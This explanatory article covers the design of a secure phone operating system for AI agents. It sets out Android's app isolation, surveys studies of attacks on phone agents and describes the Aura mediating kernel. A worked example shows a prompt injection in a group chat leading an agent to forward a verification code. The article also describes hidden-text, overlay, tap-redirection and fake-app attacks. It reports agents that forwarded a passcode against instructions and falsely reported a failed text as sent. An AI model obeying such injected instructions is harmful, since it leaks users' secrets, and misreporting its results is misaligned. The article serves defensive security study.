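# Designing a secure phone operating system for AI agents

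## How phones isolate apps today, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions for a user. On a phone, an agent might read a message, open a shopping app, fill a basket and pay, all in response to one spoken sentence. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names two existing agents, ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant and Honor's YOYO, that run as privileged parts of the phone's system. Other agents work from outside the system, through a debugging connection or Android's accessibility services, which are meant to help screen readers describe and operate apps for people with disabilities.

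Google's Android and Apple's iOS isolate each app in a sandbox and rely on the user to move information between apps. An AI agent is useful mainly because it can work across apps. The design problem is to let it do that without losing the protection the sandboxes provide.

### How Android keeps apps apart

On a desktop computer, a program usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so ransomware can rewrite the user's files without exploiting a security hole. Android's designers dropped that model. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), written by Google engineers and last revised for Android 11, states that an app is not a fully authorised agent of the user. An action goes ahead only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all consent to it.

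The oldest layer of enforcement is the user ID. Android runs on Linux, which separates the people sharing a computer by giving each a number. Android gives each app a number (between 10000 and 19999 for the phone's first user), along with a private directory and a separate process. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. If a grocery app tries to open the texting app's message database, the kernel compares the grocery app's number with that of the file's owner and refuses access. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, an attacker generally has to compromise the Linux kernel to escape this isolation on a properly configured device.

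User IDs leave a gap because an app can open its own files to every other app, and careless developers let this happen. SELinux closes the gap by having the kernel permit only the operations listed in a system-wide policy, which individual apps can't override. Android 5 extended SELinux to every process outside the kernel but put all third-party apps in one category, so separation between those apps still depended on user IDs. Android 8 added a filter on system calls, the requests an app can make to the kernel. Since Android 9, each ordinary app built for that version or later has had its own SELinux sandbox and can no longer make its data readable by all other apps.

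An app inside these walls can do little, so it needs permissions. Google's *Permissions on Android* sorts them by how much harm they could do:

- The system grants install-time permissions automatically when the user installs the app. Most of them carry little risk.
- Runtime permissions cover things like contacts, location and the microphone, and the app must put a prompt in front of the user. They date from Android 6. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that users had turned out to be badly placed to make these decisions at installation.
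- Special permissions guard stronger powers, such as drawing over other apps. No prompt is enough here; the user has to go into the settings and switch the power on.
- The system grants a signature permission only to an app that carries the same signing certificate as the app or operating system that defined the permission.

Signature permissions, which Google classes as install-time permissions, matter most for agents. A phone maker can sign its own agent to give it powers that no downloaded app could obtain, even with the user's consent. Mayrhofer and colleagues also list privileged permissions, which manufacturers assign to pre-installed apps one by one.

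Apps do communicate with one another, but through the system. When someone shares a photo, the sending app offers it, the user picks a receiving app in the share dialog, the receiving app accepts, and the platform gives it access to only that photo. Mayrhofer and colleagues use this as their model case of consent from every party. The implementation is slightly less strict than the model, because Android 17 still automatically gives the receiving app permission to write to the shared item as well as read it. Google's *Behavior changes* for all apps lists this default for change in Android 18.

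Apps can also protect what they display. If a developer sets a marker named FLAG_SECURE on a window, Android blanks that window in screenshots and keeps it off televisions and projectors. Google's *Secure sensitive activities* recommends the flag for banking apps and password managers, but warns that it does not reliably stop another app from drawing a deceptive layer on top. On some devices, the system also captures screen contents for on-device AI features. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, apps built for Android 17 lose the setting that let developers opt out of this capture, and FLAG_SECURE replaces it. A developer who wants to keep a page from the phone's AI must therefore also stop the user from taking screenshots of it.

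The protections described so far depend on the layers beneath them. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system to be secure. On an Android phone it includes the boot loader, the kernel, the hardware drivers and several system processes, and Mayrhofer and colleagues concede that anything this complex must contain bugs. Android therefore keeps its most sensitive material in a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected area whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. An attacker who controls the kernel still cannot read the cryptographic keys stored there, but may be able to make the environment use them. On phones that support it, the same area can take over the display, show a message and wait for the user to press a physical button, so that even a compromised kernel cannot forge the user's confirmation.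 The environment also supports *attestation*, a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which code the device is running. A bank's server can check that statement before it trusts the phone.

Apple's iOS achieves a similar separation by different means. Third-party apps share one Unix user account, and the kernel separates them using sandbox rules and entitlements, which are rights fixed by each app's code signature. Apple also controls which code can run, whereas Android, as Mayrhofer and colleagues described it, deliberately allows apps from any source. iOS has also traditionally given outside developers no general way to read and operate other apps' screens, which may matter more for agents than the other differences.

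### The two assumptions an agent breaks

Every check in this design identifies the caller by app. The user ID, SELinux category, permission and certificate all belong to an app, and none of them records what the app is currently doing or why. Treating the app as the unit of trust is reasonable while each app has roughly one job.

The design also relies on a person to move data between apps. The share dialog sends nothing until the user picks a destination. A contact picker gives an app only the entry the user selected, and since Android 10, only the keyboard or the app the user is typing into can read the clipboard. The user sees both ends of the transfer and knows its purpose, but no component of the system does.

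Android has always made some exceptions to app isolation. A VPN app sees other apps' network traffic, and an accessibility service can read and operate their screens. Google has restricted accessibility services over the years because malicious apps abused them. Mayrhofer and colleagues include reading content from another app's interface and injecting input into it among the attacks in their threat model. *Screen automation*, in which an agent uses an app by reading its display and simulating taps and typing, consists of the same two operations, so agents make this exception the normal way of using the phone.

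Dividing an agent into three parts helps show what goes wrong. The *planner* turns the user's request into steps. *Perception* is everything the agent takes in from screens, apps, files, messages and the web. *Execution* carries out a step in an app or system service, with effects outside the agent. In most current agents, these are only phases of one loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and describes the loop step by step. The software around the model starts a list with the standing instructions and the user's request. The model reads the whole list and produces an output. If that output calls for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the list, and the model reads the whole list again.

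Once the agent fetches a web page or a message, its text sits in the same list as the user's order. Pirch and colleagues found that four popular open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, all feed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, which they regard as a breach of the old principle of process isolation. None of the four is a phone agent, but Zou and colleagues describe the same mixing in the phone agent Doubao. Anyone who can place text in content that such an agent reads can attempt *prompt injection*, which means writing the text so that the model treats it as an instruction.

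The agent's authority makes this dangerous. Android treats the agent as one app, with the same permissions whether it is buying milk or opening the user's mail. Zou and colleagues point out that other apps cannot tell an agent's tap from a person's, so whatever the agent does in them, it does as the user. A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term is decades older than language models, and the *Application Sandbox* page uses it for ordinary apps whose world-readable files led to such tricks.

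### A grocery order with one extra line

Suppose a user is in a group chat planning a street party, and a member the user barely knows has posted a shopping list. The user tells the agent to order the groceries in that message for home delivery. Below the list, in the same message, the same person has written that the shop will text a six-digit code to confirm the delivery, and that the assistant should forward the code to a phone number given there.

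The attacker who wrote the message already has the user's email password and has just tried to log in, so the verification code texted to the user's phone comes from the email provider, not the shop. If the agent obeys the extra line, the attacker gets the code within seconds and gets into the account.

The agent in this example uses screen automation, and both the group chat and the code are in the phone's default texting app. The agent opens the chat and reads the list. It then goes back, opens the new text from the email provider, copies the code, types it into a message to the attacker's number and presses send. Finally, it orders the groceries, and the task looks successful to the user. The table shows how Android's checks apply to these steps.

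| Check | What the system compares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | The caller's number with the owner of the file | Passes. The agent opens no file of the texting app; it reads what that app draws on the screen. |
| SELinux | The process and the operation with the system policy | Passes. Each process stays inside its own category. |
| Permission to read screens and inject taps | The agent's grants with the power it uses | Passes. The user switched on the accessibility service, or the manufacturer signed the agent. |
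| Permission to read and send texts | The texting app's grants with the operation | Passes. The texting app holds both permissions, and it is the texting app that sends. |
| Share dialog | The user's choice of a receiving app | Never comes up. The agent types the code, so no app shares an item with another. |
| FLAG_SECURE | Whether the window carries the flag | Passes. Texting apps do not normally set it on conversations. |
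| Verified boot and attestation | The running system code with its signed version | Passes. The phone is genuine and unmodified. |

Google has tightened Android's rules on verification codes, and these rules come closest to helping. Android Authority reported that, since Android 15, the system has replaced codes with a placeholder when an app it doesn't trust reads the user's notifications. *Add RECEIVE_SENSITIVE_NOTIFICATIONS permission*, Redman's proposed change to software from the KDE project, notes that only system apps signed by the manufacturer and apps in certain roles can get permission to read the real text. Before Android 17, the system also withheld text messages with codes in one machine-readable format from most apps for three hours. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, Android 17 extends this delay to a second such format and, for apps built for that version, to ordinary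 texts that contain a code.

An agent that runs as a normal app and requests incoming texts from Android would thus get the code three hours late, when it is probably useless. The user has to see the code immediately, so the default texting app is exempt from the delay, as Help Net Security's *Android 17 second beta expands privacy controls for contacts, SMS and local networks* confirms. The agent can instead read the code from that app's screen. A manufacturer's agent might not need to read the screen if it holds one of the trusted roles.

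Zou and colleagues showed that an agent can pass on sensitive content in practice. In one of their tests on Doubao, the user asked the agent to forward the latest message. The agent opened the unread messages, copied a text that held sensitive content such as a verification code, and forwarded it to another contact without objecting. Because the user had requested the forwarding, the test involved no injection. It shows only that nothing stopped the agent from sending a secret it had read.

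The developer of the texting app could set FLAG_SECURE, which blocks screenshots. In the same series of tests, Doubao failed to take screenshots of pages with the flag, so it would hide the code from an agent that works from images. If the flag covered the whole app, it would also hide the shopping list and stop the user from taking screenshots of conversations. Some agents read the accessibility services' structured description of the screen, including its labels and buttons. Google presents the flag as a protection for images and displays, so it may not hide the code from these agents.

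Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announces warnings from an on-device AI model about apps that forward text messages to another number. A warning does not block the operation, and in the grocery case the user's own texting app sends the text as part of its ordinary work.

Android checks whether a given app may perform a given operation, and here the user has allowed every operation. The harm comes from combining them, when the agent sends a secret from one conversation to a phone number from another because a stranger wrote an instruction to do so. Android doesn't record that connection. A well-trained model may recognise the stranger's instruction as an attack and ignore it, but then the protection comes entirely from the model's judgement on that occasion and not from the operating system.

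### What isolating planner, perception and execution would mean

If the planner were isolated from perception, what the agent reads could fill in blanks in the plan but could not add a step. The planner would see only the user's sentence and would fix the steps from that: get the list out of this message, find each item in the grocery app, and order them to the home address. Milk and charcoal would then be filled in as values. The line about the code would also be treated as a value, so at worst the agent would enter it in the grocery app's search box.

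Perception and execution also need to be separate, because the part that reads the stranger's message will sometimes be tricked by it. That part should not be able to tap, type or send, and it should see only what its step requires. If it had been given access to one message instead of the whole texting app, it would not have seen the code.

Isolating the planner from execution would mean that the planner can propose steps but not perform them. A separate component, classically called a *reference monitor*, must then decide whether each step goes ahead. A reference monitor checks every access, nobody can bypass or alter it, and it is small enough to verify. The Linux kernel checks access to files, although it is far too large to verify. Today's phones have no equivalent for checking an agent's steps.

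Such a monitor would need something finer than app permissions. A *capability* is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits particular operations on it. For the grocery order, the agent might receive a capability to place one order, at one shop, up to a set price, instead of a general right to press any button on the phone. Android does something similar when it gives an app access to a single shared photo. A *taint label* records where data came from and follows it into anything derived from it. The code would be labeled as coming from the email provider's text, and the attacker's number as coming from the group chat. The monitor could then refuse to send a secret to a destination that a stranger supplied, even if the secret had been summarized or translated along the way.

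These separations suit requests whose steps the planner can foresee. They are harder to maintain if the user says "do whatever Anna asks for in her message", because the message then has to shape the plan, and Anna's text contains both data and instructions. The separations also don't ensure that the data is trustworthy. An attacker who cannot get the code can still add twelve bottles of champagne to the list, since champagne is a valid grocery item. The price limit in the capability might block that. If the message also gave a delivery address, the agent would have to ignore it and use the home address in the user's own settings.

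## What tests of phone agents have found

Researchers have attacked working phone agents in ways much like the grocery example, and every agent they tested failed at least one test. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried eleven kinds of attack on nine agents. Zou and colleagues published an analysis of ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant in February 2026. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, published in July 2026, Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried seven attacks on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA.

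These five agents run on a PC and control the phone through its debugging connection, while Doubao is part of the phone's system. Some of the flaws come from the PC setup and would disappear in a finished product, but an operating system has to deal with the rest.

### Three sources of harm

The tests cover three ways in which things can go wrong:

- A hostile app. The user has installed an app that looks harmless but interferes with what the agent sees or does. The app doesn't control the operating system. In some tests it needs no special permission, and in others the user has allowed it to draw over other apps or to act as an accessibility service.
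- Hostile content. The attacker has nothing installed on the phone and simply sends a message, email or post that the agent will read, as the stranger in the group chat did.
- An agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved. Zou and colleagues asked Doubao to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note that the passcode must not go into the message. Doubao sent the passcode anyway.

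Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers who have root access (full control of the operating system) or physical access to the phone, or who tampered with the agent's software before the user got it.

### What Doubao can do and what it refuses

*Turing Test on Screen* (2026) names the Nubia M153 as one phone that carries Doubao. Zou and colleagues tested the agent as a black box, judging it by its behaviour and not its code. They planted fake apps and misleading content on a phone, gave the agent tasks to do on it, and recorded what it did. They also listed the permissions its three components hold.

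| Component | Main permissions | What these allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kernel | Draw over other apps; read shared storage | Continuous monitoring in the background |
| Assistant | Record audio; read protected settings; list all installed apps | Listening, and building a profile of the phone |
| AutoAction | Read the frame buffer; capture protected video output; inject input; list, reorder and close running apps | Seeing and operating almost any app |

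The AI Kernel is not the operating system's kernel, despite its name. The AutoAction component does the user's tasks. It can read whatever the phone displays from the frame buffer, the memory that holds the screen image. It can also open an app on a *virtual display*, a screen that exists only in memory, and operate it there while the user does something else on the real screen.

AutoAction keeps all these powers regardless of the task. An agent summarizing an article can still press any button in any app it can open. Zou and colleagues call this "God Mode" and warn that whoever compromises the agent effectively controls the phone.

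Doubao did less than its permissions allowed. AutoAction has permission to capture protected video output, but FLAG_SECURE still blocked its screenshots. Doubao refused to delete emails or transfer money, and it raised an alert about sensitive information. Zou and colleagues also found that it no longer worked with some high-stakes apps, including banking and messaging apps. They accept that this reduces the risk but say it also makes the agent less useful.

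The refusals depend on the kind of action or app, not on where information came from or where it is going, so Doubao could refuse a bank transfer and still forward a verification code.

### Seven attacks on five open-source agents

Zhang and colleagues put all seven attacks into one Android app and ran it on two ordinary phones with Android 14 and 15. They ran each attack 20 times per agent, using the model that the agent's developers recommended or a close substitute. The table groups the attacks by missing boundary.

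| Attack | Missing boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the screen too faint for a person to see | Perception to planning | All six models tested read it in at least 18 of 20 trials |
| Text in parts of the screen image hidden by rounded corners or the camera | Perception to planning | All five agents read it |
| Changes to the screenshot before the agent receives it | Perception to planning | 19 or 20 of 20 against four agents; MobA was immune |
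| Model output that runs as a command on the controlling PC | Planning to execution | 20 of 20 against four agents; Open-AutoGLM was immune |
| Fake login page over the real app | Agent to app identity | All five agents typed in the password, 20 of 20 each |
| Interception of text that the agent broadcasts to its keyboard | Agent to app identity | 20 of 20 against Open-AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA; the other two were immune |
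| Reading typed text through an accessibility service | Agent to app identity | 20 of 20 against all five agents |

At least six of the seven attacks succeeded against each agent, but the criterion for success varied. For the three attacks on perception, Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model read the hidden text or recognized a hidden image, whether or not it obeyed. These scores show that an attacker can get instructions to the planner without the user seeing them, but they don't measure whether the planner follows them.

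In a separate demonstration, AppAgent did obey hidden text. The user had asked it to send a message to a friend. The hidden text first persuaded it to wait, and altered text then led it to type something that the PC controlling the phone ran as a command. This allowed an app confined to its sandbox on the phone to reach that PC.

### From perception to planning

Doubao's standard version and a version that reasons more both resisted all ten prompt injections that Zou and colleagues took from MobileSafetyBench, a public set of safety tests. But each still carried out about 40% of the harmful tasks in the wider test.

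However, a fixed set of injections is a weak test. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a phone agent in 83 attack scenarios across 12 apps. The hostile material was either text inside ordinary content, such as an email, or a fake dialog inside an unofficial copy of an app. Templates from earlier benchmarks succeeded 6.8% of the time. The rate rose to 85.1% when an automated attacker fitted the wording to the page and revised it after each failure, with up to 15 evaluations per task. The templates and the adapted attacks appeared at the same points in the task, so the difference comes from their content.

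Jin and colleagues could rerun the same agent on the same task until some version of the attack succeeded, so the higher figure doesn't mean that a stranger's first message would work 85% of the time. In some of the scenarios with hostile text, an attack also counted as a success if the agent merely failed to finish its task. But a real attacker can also practise on their own phone, and Doubao's perfect score covers only injections that were already public.

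In fixed tests, the agent may also never see the attack. When a human expert chose in advance where to place the hostile text, Gemini never reached that page in 13.3% of the tasks, and GUI-Owl, a smaller model that can run on the phone itself, never reached it in 22.9%. A benchmark would record those runs as safe. GUI-Owl was also easier to fool when it did reach the page, where the old templates succeeded 34.5% of the time. This is a problem for phone makers who want to keep personal data on the device, because they need small models to do it. Older open-source agents do no better. *DIBench* (2026) reports that one standard type of injection succeeded in 43.7% of cases against AppAgent running on Qwen3-VL.

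Doubao followed the false instruction when it came from another app. Zou and colleagues installed an app that had permission to draw over other apps and to act as an accessibility service. When Doubao opened Gmail on its virtual display, the app showed a notice there that the network was slow and that clicking "Refresh" would load the email. Doubao added the click to its plan and carried it out. Zou and colleagues explain that the hostile app could use such a click to trigger a different action, such as confirming a subscription.

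The notice appeared only on the virtual display, so a user watching the phone would have seen nothing unusual. Zou and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran for their case studies, so this one shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

Wu and colleagues found some agents that on-screen instructions did not redirect. They tested five open-source frameworks, all running GPT-4o, and four commercial agents, anonymized as A to D. Agents A and B inject input directly into the system, as phone makers' own agents do, while C and D work through accessibility services. Misleading text on the screen redirected all five frameworks, in 2 to 10 of 10 trials depending on the framework. It never redirected A, B or C. Agent D followed the text in 8 of 10 trials when working from images, and in none when working from the structured description of the screen.

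Agents A, B and C largely follow scripts that their developers wrote in advance. The language model interprets the user's request, and the script determines the steps. This is a simple form of the separation between planner and perception, since nothing on the screen affects the choice of steps. When a hostile app added a window that changed the structure of the screen, the three agents failed in 10 of 10 trials because their scripts could no longer find the right buttons. This let the attacker stop the task but not replace it with another.

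### From planning to execution

An agent that uses screen automation takes a screenshot, decides what to do, and then taps a position on the screen. Android delivers the tap to whatever is at that position by then. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the delay between screenshot and tap in five open-source agents and found averages of 4 to 15 seconds, which is long enough for the screen to change.

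Their hostile app used the delay to bring a different app to the front, so that a harmless tap landed on a button the agent had never seen. The hostile app had none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. Redirecting a single tap worked every time against six open-source agents. Qian and colleagues then tried 15 complete tasks, including sending a text, installing an app and making a purchase. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun carried out all 15, and AppAgent, the most resistant of the six, carried out 10.

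This attack works without deceiving the model, which chose the right action for the screen it saw. The mistake arose afterwards, so training models to recognize prompt injections wouldn't help.

A confirmation dialog gives an agent a chance to reconsider, but a hostile app can influence the agent's answer. When an unexpected dialog asked whether to delete files, the agents declined in 59 of 60 trials. When the hostile app had first claimed that storage was full and needed clearing, they agreed in 34 of 60 trials, including all ten of AutoGLM's.

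The same delay causes errors even without an attacker. Zou and colleagues saw Doubao struggle with Bluetooth pairing because the list of devices kept refreshing. By the time the agent had worked out where to tap, the device it wanted could have moved. The agent can also be wrong about what it has already done. In another test, Doubao tried to send a text from a phone without a SIM card and reported success, although the screen showed that sending had failed.

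Wu and colleagues tested a partial remedy on an older agent, Mobile-Agent-v2. They made it tie each action to a particular element on the screen, check the screen again before acting, and check text more strictly. Pop-ups and invisible overlays, which had succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, no longer worked. Misleading text on the screen still succeeded in 2 of 10. There is also still a short gap between the agent's check and its tap. Only the operating system could guarantee that the tap reaches the app the agent intended, because only the operating system delivers it.

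### Between agents and apps

A phone agent often can't tell which app it is dealing with. Zou and colleagues asked Doubao to open WeChat and Gmail on a phone with counterfeit versions, and it opened the counterfeits. It identified the apps by things an attacker can copy, such as the icon, the name or a link.

Wu and colleagues found that copied icons and names fooled three of the open-source frameworks in 10 of 10 trials. The icons did not fool the four commercial agents, because they ask Android to open an app by its package name, the identifier that each installed app has. But all four opened forged apps that used the right package name. This result needs some caution because Wu and colleagues had first replaced the genuine apps with the forgeries, and an attacker would have to get the user to do the same.

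All four commercial agents also failed tests with deep links, which open a particular page inside an app. A hostile app can register for the same links as a genuine one. In one test, the hostile app intercepted a navigation request that contained the start and end of the user's journey. This attack is more realistic than forging package names because the genuine app could stay on the phone.

Android already has better evidence of an app's identity, since every app carries its developer's signing certificate. Neither Doubao nor the agents in the forgery tests checked it before handing over the user's task. Checking the certificate would not have helped with the fake login page in the study by Zhang and colleagues, because the agent had opened the genuine app and another app then covered it. To detect the fake page, the agent would need to know which app had drawn it.

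Because an agent's taps look like the user's, a bank that would let agents check balances but not make payments cannot tell which requests come from an agent. According to Zou and colleagues, apps that defend themselves against automated malware treat agents as malware too.

### Flaws of prototypes and flaws of built-in agents

Of the agents tested in these studies, Doubao and agents A and B from Wu and colleagues come closest to being part of the phone. The table compares them with the open-source agents.

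| Failure | Open-source agents | Built-in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model output runs as a command on a PC | Four of five in Zhang and colleagues | Does not arise, as no PC controls the phone |
| Another app alters the saved screenshot | Four of five in Zhang and colleagues | Avoidable: Doubao can read the screen image from memory |
| Other apps read what the agent types | All five in Zhang and colleagues | The broadcast is avoidable, but an accessibility service could still read the text |
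| Content on the screen changes the plan | All five in Wu and colleagues | Not A or B; Doubao obeyed the false "Refresh" notice |
| The screen changes before the tap lands | All six in Qian and colleagues | Pop-ups caught B in 10 of 10 trials but never A; changing lists confused Doubao |
| A fake app or page passes as real | All five in Zhang and colleagues | A, B and Doubao |

The flaws that come from the PC arrangement have known fixes. MobA sends screenshots straight to the PC, so no other app can access them on the way. Open-AutoGLM encodes the text it types, which stops the PC from treating any of it as a command. Neither project had adopted the other's fix. The Hacker News checked all five projects on July 17, 2026, and found that the code that allowed these attacks was still there. Zhang told the site that the maintainers had not replied to his team's private warnings, and that the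 team knew of no use of the techniques outside controlled tests.

The evidence on built-in agents is thinner. Wu and colleagues tested A and B in 2025, and phone makers may have changed both since. Zhang and colleagues' study excluded phone makers' agents, so the success rates it measured don't apply to Doubao. Still, fake apps fooled all three built-in agents, and none of the fixes for PC-driven prototypes would prevent that.

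The tests also cover only Android. Zhang and colleagues note that iOS does not let apps draw over one another, so attacks that place a false layer over a real app would not transfer directly. A hostile message in an email or chat, however, looks the same on either system.

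## The case for a new operating system with a mediating kernel

Many of the attacks in these tests worked because the agent learned about the phone by looking at its screen. Zou and colleagues concluded from their work on Doubao that patching such an agent, for example by masking sensitive parts of the screenshot, does not remove this cause. They want agents and apps to exchange structured messages instead. Every message would pass through a *mediating kernel*, a trusted layer that can inspect and block it.

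Aura keeps Android's user IDs, SELinux labels and programming interfaces, although its designers describe it as a clean-slate operating system. It adds a layer that agents are not supposed to be able to bypass.

### Why a screen is hard to audit

When an agent taps the screen, Android receives the tap's position. The tap might send a message, pay a bill or close an advert, depending on what the app has drawn there, and Android doesn't have that information. A structured request for the same step would include the operation, the recipient and the text. A program could check each field against a rule before the step is carried out, and a person could understand the log afterwards. Tools that control a phone through its debugging connection leave a log of little more than coordinates.

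Reading the screen causes similar problems. A screenshot contains everything on the display, so if a private message arrives while the agent is booking a ticket, the notification goes to the model along with the timetable. In Aura, a booking agent has no interface to the phone's notifications, so it can't receive them even when they appear on screen. A screenshot also doesn't record which app drew each part of it, which is why fake login pages and overlays fooled so many agents. An app can sign a structured message, which lets the recipient verify where it came from.

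Structured replies also let the agent know what happened. If an app returned the status "failed", a false report like Doubao's about the text it couldn't send would be less likely. Bluetooth pairing would become a call with a definite result, so it would no longer matter that the list of devices keeps moving.

Zou and colleagues doubt that better models would solve these problems. Doubao's mode with more reasoning completed only one more of 35 routine tasks than the standard mode, and it failed some that the standard mode completed. This comparison of two modes of one product is weak evidence about models in general.

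The argument is weaker for content than for actions, because an action has few fields and a program can check them. The stranger's shopping list would still reach the planner as a well-formed reply from the texting app, with the extra line included. An app's reply also doesn't prove what the app did, since a hostile app can return a false "sent" as easily as it can show one on screen.

### The parts of Aura

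Aura divides the work of a phone agent among three kinds of component:

- The *System Agent* is the planner. It turns the user's request into steps, chooses which apps should carry them out and keeps track of progress. The phone maker signs it and gives it system privileges, but it has no means of operating other companies' apps.
- An *App Agent* does the work inside one app or service. It runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs for its step. Some App Agents are simple tools, such as a calculator or a booking interface. Others contain a language model and reason for themselves.
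- The *Agent Kernel* sits between them and carries all their messages. It is neither Android's Linux kernel nor the Doubao component called AI Kernel. Before it delivers anything, it checks each agent's signed identity card, which includes a ceiling on what that agent may ever do.

An attacker who controls Doubao's AutoAction component controls the phone. In Aura, an attacker who tricks the System Agent still has to get requests past the kernel, and one who tricks the grocery App Agent is confined to the grocery app. However, someone has to write an App Agent for every app. Zou and colleagues expect app makers to do this because they would compete for agents' business.

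Other researchers have proposed similar layers. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a survey, groups Aura with ArbiterOS, AgentOS and UFO². Like Aura, UFO² has a central agent and one agent per app, but it runs on desktop computers and combines programming interfaces with screen automation, whereas Aura's evaluation uses only structured interfaces.

### The grocery order in Aura

In the grocery example, the shopping list in the group chat comes with a stranger's line telling the assistant to forward a verification code.

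The Agent Kernel first scans the user's request for personal data, because the System Agent's model may run in the cloud. Fixed patterns catch card numbers, email addresses and national ID numbers, and a small model on the phone looks for less regular details, such as a home address in the middle of a sentence. If the scan finds something, the kernel holds the request and asks the user whether to send it, remove the detail or stop. In their overview, Zou and colleagues apply this redaction to all external content, but their detailed description defines it only for the user's input. If redaction also covered incoming messages, it might remove the attacker's phone number before the message reached the planner.

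The System Agent then plans three steps: get the message, find the items and place the order. It passes the first step to the texting App Agent, which returns the message as an *observation*. The App Agent signs the observation and attaches evidence such as the time and the system's identifier for the source. The kernel checks the signature before the System Agent receives the text.

This step would stop several of the attacks in the tests, because a fake page drawn over the texting app couldn't produce a valid signature. It wouldn't stop the stranger, because the extra line really is in the message and the texting App Agent would sign it along with the milk and charcoal.

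Next, the kernel marks the message as data in the System Agent's prompt and tells the model not to follow orders inside it. The model may still follow the stranger's order and fetch the text message containing the code.

Aura has a second defence, which does not depend on the model detecting the attack. It tags every item in the agent's memory by its source. The user's input, once screened, and the System Agent's internal state count as *verified*. Everything from outside counts as *tainted*, and so does anything the agent derives from it, even if the agent stores the result and retrieves it weeks later. The attacker's phone number and the code are therefore both tainted.

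To forward the code, the System Agent has to ask the texting App Agent to send a text. The kernel checks this request against the App Agent's ceiling, which permits sending texts. But the kernel also keeps a register of *critical nodes*, which are sensitive calls to Android's programming interfaces, such as those for making payments, reading contacts, installing apps and sending data over the network. The kernel suspends any such call, whichever agent made it. Zou and colleagues list premium-rate texts among their examples but not ordinary ones. However, their kernel did stop a messaging call in the evaluation, so the register presumably covers both.

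The suspended call contains tainted data, so the kernel shows the user a confirmation card and lets the call proceed only if the user approves it. A language model called the validator also compares critical calls with the user's original request and can request confirmation itself.

The last barrier is a list of network domains. Each App Agent declares in advance which servers it needs, and the kernel drops a request to any other server before data leaves the phone. The list would prevent a tricked grocery agent from sending the user's address to an attacker's website. It would not stop the code from leaking, because the code leaves in a text message. Even if the group chat were in an internet messaging app, the code would reach the attacker through the messaging company's servers, which are on that app's list.

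So the attack most likely ends at the confirmation card, where the user decides whether to send a six-digit code to an unfamiliar number. The genuine order ends at the same kind of card, because its items also come from the stranger's message and are therefore tainted, and paying is a critical node. Sending data over the network is also a critical node, so the rule, read literally, would require approval even to search the shop's online catalogue for charcoal. Aura's tags record only whether data came from outside, not whether it is secret. Zou and colleagues don't report how often Aura asked for confirmation.

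### Which steps follow fixed rules

A deterministic step always gives the same answer for the same input, and an attacker can't change that answer through persuasion. Zou and colleagues present Aura as a move towards this kind of control. The table shows how much of it the pipeline achieves.

| Step | Fixed rule | Judgement by a model or the user |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The kernel verifies the signature | None |
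| Redaction | Patterns find card numbers and the like | A model finds other personal data; the user decides what to send |
| Screening for malicious requests | A list of forbidden phrases | An optional model in the cloud judges the meaning |
| Separating data from instructions | The kernel adds the markings | The planner's model has to respect them |
| Memory tags | The tag depends on the point of entry | The user can remove the taint |
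| Permissions | The kernel enforces the ceiling | The System Agent's model works out what each step needs |
| Critical nodes | The kernel suspends every listed call | The validator and the user decide what proceeds |
| Network domains | The kernel blocks servers that are not on the list | None |

The fixed rules determine when Aura must stop and ask, but they rarely settle the answer, except at the signature check, the permission ceiling and the network list.

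The memory tags also depend on tracking what the agent derives from tainted data, and Zou and colleagues do not explain how to do this. Anything derived from tainted data is supposed to inherit the tag, but a language model reads its whole context at once, and its output does not show which parts it used. The kernel could treat everything the model writes after reading the message as tainted, which would be safe but would mean still more confirmation cards. Otherwise, the kernel has to estimate where each piece of output came from.

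Neither the System Agent nor the kernel reads the raw data inside an app's sandbox, a limitation Zou and colleagues call "Contextual Blindness". An instruction to post a comment may look harmless to both even if the post in question is hate speech. Aura therefore relies on app developers to filter what their own App Agents read and to refuse unsuitable actions. If a grocery App Agent contains a language model and reads product reviews, an attacker can try to inject instructions through a review. The ceiling and the network list would limit the damage, but the grocery company would have to prevent the injection.

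To gain speed, manufacturers could also use an optional mode in which, once an operation has passed the validator, later operations of the same type in that session go ahead while the validator checks them in the background. If the validator finds a problem, the kernel stops letting these operations run ahead of the check and alerts the user. A late check is tolerable for reading a contact, but not for sending a text, which can't be recalled.

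### What the evaluation found

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with Doubao's two modes on 80 tasks they selected from MobileSafetyBench. Thirty-five were routine, low-risk tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a ticket. The other 45 were high-risk tasks, in which the agent failed if it carried out the harmful instruction.

| Measure | Doubao, standard | Doubao, more reasoning | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
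| Routine tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| Harmful tasks carried out | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time per task | About 441 seconds | About 513 seconds | About 69 seconds |

Aura failed two routine tasks. In one, the System Agent misread a success signal and called the same interface repeatedly until it reached the 800-second time limit. In the other, the validator misclassified a harmless operation as dangerous and blocked it.

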